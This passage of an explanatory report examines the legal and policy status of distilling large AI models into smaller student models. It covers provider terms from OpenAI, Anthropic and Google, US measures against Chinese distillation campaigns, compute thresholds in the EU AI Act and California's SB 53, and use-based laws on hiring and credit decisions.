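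Even if the teacher is proprietary, its provider has no technical control over a student that already runs offline. The provider could close the travel company's account, but it could not see what the classifier is used for, correct its errors or switch it off. If the provider learned about the classifier, it would have to rely on its contract with the company or on the law.

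## What contracts, export rules and AI laws cover

The large American providers mostly allow their customers to train small classifiers. The US government's 2026 measures target Chinese developers of large models. Where AI laws have size thresholds, these are hundreds of times too high to cover a small classifier, but laws on particular uses, such as hiring and lending, do apply to it.

### What providers' contracts allow

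OpenAI forbids business customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or sell them to third parties. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already contained this exception. The current terms are dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to them, recorded none between August and late October. The exception very probably remains in the current terms, because it is still in a version for government buyers that OpenAI supplies with an addendum from April 2026.

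The exception covers the travel company's message sorter while it stays in-house, but not if the company sells it to other travel firms or uploads it for anyone to download. The sale would be a breach only if the sorter competes with OpenAI's products, but OpenAI could argue that it does, because the buyers might otherwise pay to sort their messages with GPT-6 Luna. The exception doesn't cover a student model that writes replies to customers, even if the company never shares it.

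Anthropic's commercial terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, forbid using its services "to train competing AI models" without approval. The terms do not define "competing", but Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may train tools for sentiment analysis, categorisation, information extraction and summarisation, but not general chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The page doesn't require customers to keep the permitted tools in-house.

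The same page prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, this would ban the sentiment tools that the page allows, since a label is a training target. Anthropic presumably means to ban only competing models, but a cautious company would ask for written confirmation. A developer should also check which terms cover the account, because Anthropic's consumer terms are broader and list training any machine-learning model as an example of competing with its services.

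Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services", with no exception for classifiers. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, the March 2026 version keeps this ban. Google's general terms go further. ConductAtlas describes them as prohibiting using Google's AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models.

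| Student | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used in-house | Expressly allowed | Listed as allowed | Allowed if it does not compete |
| Classifier sold to other firms | Allowed only if it does not compete | Type listed as allowed | Allowed only if it does not compete |
| Model that writes replies to customers | Depends on the meaning of "compete" | Probably barred if its replies are open-ended | Depends on the meaning of "compete" |

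Open-weight teachers also have licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3, the teacher that Pecher and colleagues used, forbids using its output to improve any other large language model. A student that writes text would count as a large language model, though a 560-million-parameter classifier arguably would not. Meta's later licence for Llama 3.1 allows such training, but any resulting model that the developer distributes must have a name beginning with "Llama". DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation.

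### What a provider can do about a breach

OpenAI's agreement gives the customer ownership of the output, so the limit on training is a promise by the customer. Someone who downloads a dataset the customer published has not made that promise, so OpenAI would need another legal basis to act against that person.

OpenAI can suspend the customer's account, end the agreement if the customer does not correct a serious breach within 30 days, and claim damages, usually through arbitration. Under the May 2025 version of the agreement, a customer that breaches the training restriction can be liable for lost profits, but its total liability can't exceed what it paid in the previous 12 months unless the breach involved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A company that spent a few hundred dollars on synthetic messages and honestly misread "compete" would therefore owe little, though the cap might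 not protect a company that knowingly trained a rival model.

That version doesn't require a departing customer to delete models trained on the output, and it doesn't list the training restriction among the clauses that remain in force after the agreement ends. A court or arbitrator might still find that the restriction applies to output the customer obtained before then, but OpenAI would have to argue for that.

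Both companies exempt training inside their own fine-tuning services, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* confirm. This suits them because they still run the resulting model and can stop it. Anthropic restricts other training partly because safeguards are lost and it cannot see how people use the new model. Its list of permitted tools suggests it worries much less about classifiers.

### US measures against distillation

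On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments: the government will share what it knows about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign groups accountable.

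The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies and creates no duties for companies that train models. It also treats ordinary distillation into smaller models as a recognised practice, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further. It was introduced on April 15, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to identify, within 180 days, which groups from countries of concern had extracted capabilities from American frontier models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names.

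Officials would then vote on whether to add each group to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The president could also choose to freeze a group's property. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Just Security noted that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

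Neither measure is aimed at an American or European company that trains a classifier through an account it opened honestly. Sanctions could still affect such a company through the models it builds on. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese laboratory's property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use that laboratory's open-weight models. Many student models start from Alibaba's Qwen. A developer could lose the right to deal with the maker of its base model even if its training data came from an approved source.

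In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of running distillation campaigns that had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that the companies get around regional restrictions through a grey market of proxies called transfer stations. The advisory recommends defences but imposes no penalties, and it describes distillation itself as legitimate and useful.

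### The Chinese response

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that US Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. They warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard way to develop AI, and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

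Their general point is correct, and the American agencies accept it. The dispute is about how the companies got the text. Buying access through fraudulent accounts breaks a contract and may break other laws, whatever the buyer does with the text. Calling the training itself theft is harder to justify when the provider's terms give customers ownership of the output, though the provider could argue that someone who used a false identity never acquired those rights.

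Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate records and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

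The documents also show that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though it does not instruct companies to copy American models. Much of what it encourages is therefore the ordinary development of small models for particular jobs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because companies can get repeated use out of one expensive query. The travel company would train a student model for the same reason.

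### How much distillation explains China's progress

The American agencies say distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and that it makes development much faster and cheaper. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic said in its February disclosure that the Chinese companies' advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

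Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed the official's claim. They told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert and Millidge also think distillation's contribution to the leading models is limited and shrinking, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's account records are good evidence that companies collected its models' output and of which abilities they wanted, but not of how much worse the resulting models would have been without it. That can't be determined from the amount of output collected either. DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure was much smaller than the dataset used to train OpenThinker3, while Alibaba's later campaign was many times larger.

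Comparing the text with a model's whole training set is also misleading, because a small amount of text can matter a great deal, as OpenThinker3's gains showed. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from an American model would be a tiny fraction of the total.

The sceptics' evidence has different weaknesses. Lambert and Millidge reason from how developers generally train models, without access to the six companies' data. Reuters' two sources may know more about that data, but they are anonymous, and people close to Chinese developers have an interest in crediting the developers' engineering. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American text, but no company has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show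 how important distillation was to any particular laboratory.

The evidence so far suggests that distillation helped and can save a developer months of work on particular skills, but it does not show that distillation mattered more than every other cause. The case is stronger for small reasoning models, since DeepSeek and the OpenThoughts researchers both got large gains from a teacher model's traces alone.

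### What this means for chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on November 16, 2026, it announced further limits. Distillation weakens these controls because a developer can buy answers that would otherwise take a lot of computing power to produce. Millidge observes that a model can also learn from the best of its own attempts, but this takes more computing power, so text from a stronger teacher partly replaces chips.

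Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced chips, Reuters notes. A company still has to pretrain its own base model and serve its customers. Anthropic argues that collecting and using output at scale also takes advanced chips, so it sees distillation campaigns as a reason to keep chip export controls. IAPS, a policy research institute, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government should address distillation and chip access together.

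If the American official is right about the main cause, closing fraudulent accounts should slow Chinese developers considerably, and chip controls alone will achieve less than hoped. If Lambert and Millidge are right, closing the accounts will matter less, because the developers are limited mainly by computing power for reinforcement learning. Chip controls restrict that computing power directly, although better engineering can reduce how much the developers need. People who disagree about distillation can therefore still support chip controls.

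None of this affects a small classifier. Training a 66-million-parameter student for three passes over 200,000 synthetic messages of 100 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations. Ordinary gaming graphics cards can perform 20 trillion operations a second, and at that rate the training would take about 20 minutes.

Export rules could also apply to the trained model itself. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models, but only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. OpenAI's contract also bars use from unsupported countries and on behalf of people on US sanctions lists. These terms govern access to the teacher, but a finished student is a file that is much easier to move.

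### Laws with compute and revenue thresholds

Several AI laws apply to models based on the number of operations used to train them. Lawmakers chose this measure because it is easy to estimate in advance and roughly tracks how capable a general-purpose model will be.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model and publish a summary of its training content, among other things. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test for serious dangers and report incidents.

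California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold after amendments brought it closer to California's law.

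The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 is unusual because it mentioned distillation. It covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, but only if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The travel company's training would cost about $50, and even the data for a small reasoning model would cost far less than $5 million.

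To see how a student fares under these laws, count everything that went into it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The total is then roughly

$$C = C_{\text{base}} + 2N_T D_{\text{gen}} + 6N_S D_{\text{train}}$$

where *N<sub>T</sub>* and *N<sub>S</sub>* are the parameters of the teacher and student, *D*<sub>gen</sub> is the number of tokens the teacher writes, and *D*<sub>train</sub> is the number the student trains on, counting repeats. The middle term belongs in the sum because the AI Act expressly counts synthetic data generation as part of training.

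Pretraining DistilBERT took about 90 hours on eight processors. If each had run at its full theoretical speed of 125 trillion operations a second throughout, *C*<sub>base</sub> would be 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A 70-billion-parameter teacher would use 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to write the 200,000 messages, not counting long prompts. The final training adds the 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculated above, for a total of about 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

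| Rule | Threshold in operations | Student's total as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3% |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.003% |
| California, frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.0003% |

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models would not cover the classifier at any size, because it returns labels and cannot generate text. California's law would not cover a travel company with billions in revenue either, because the revenue test applies only to companies that train frontier models.

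The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from which OpenThinker3 started took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to pretrain, enough for a model that generates text to count as general-purpose in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here about 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If QwQ-32B wrote 1.2 million examples of 5,000 tokens each and OpenThinker3 trained on them five times, writing and training together would take under 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than 1% of that limit. OpenThinker3's maker would therefore not take on a model provider's duties, even though the model's scores in the mathematics contests rose severalfold.

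Compute thresholds work badly for distilled models because much of the computing went into training the teacher. The Act's phrase "synthetic data generation" most naturally covers running the teacher, not training it. If lawmakers also counted the teacher's training, Llama 3 70B would add about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to the total for each of its students. That would bring capable reasoning models under the EU's rules, but also huge numbers of small, low-risk tools, such as those that write replies about luggage. A test of what the student can do would separate the two groups better, though someone would have to run it on every model.

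### Laws on what the model does

Other laws apply to a decision regardless of which model helped to make it. The recruitment firm that sorts biographies by profession could use the results to choose whom to interview. New York City requires employers that rely heavily on such a tool to commission an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. The city's definition of these tools covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, regardless of the model's size.

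The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The city's law requires the employer to publish the results but does not set a minimum ratio. Separate laws prohibit discrimination. A classifier could produce such a gap if it had learned from its teacher model's synthetic biographies that engineers are usually men, and the firm could not excuse the gap on the grounds that it came from the teacher model.

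Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific main reasons. A student model trained only on a large model's "approve" and "refuse" labels doesn't output reasons, so the lender must reliably work out which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. That may be easier with a small model the lender owns than with a large one it can only reach through an API, because the lender can test its own model as often as it likes.

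The EU's AI Act treats most systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever their size. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. A company that builds such a system for its own use has these duties as well as those of a user. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027.

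Regulators can enforce these laws without knowing how a company trained its model, because they can examine its decisions and talk to the people affected. The laws therefore suit small offline models better than thresholds or provider contracts do. But they protect people only in the situations they list, and they depend on a regulator being willing to act. A government is unlikely, for example, to act against its own police force for using a classifier to find the government's critics.
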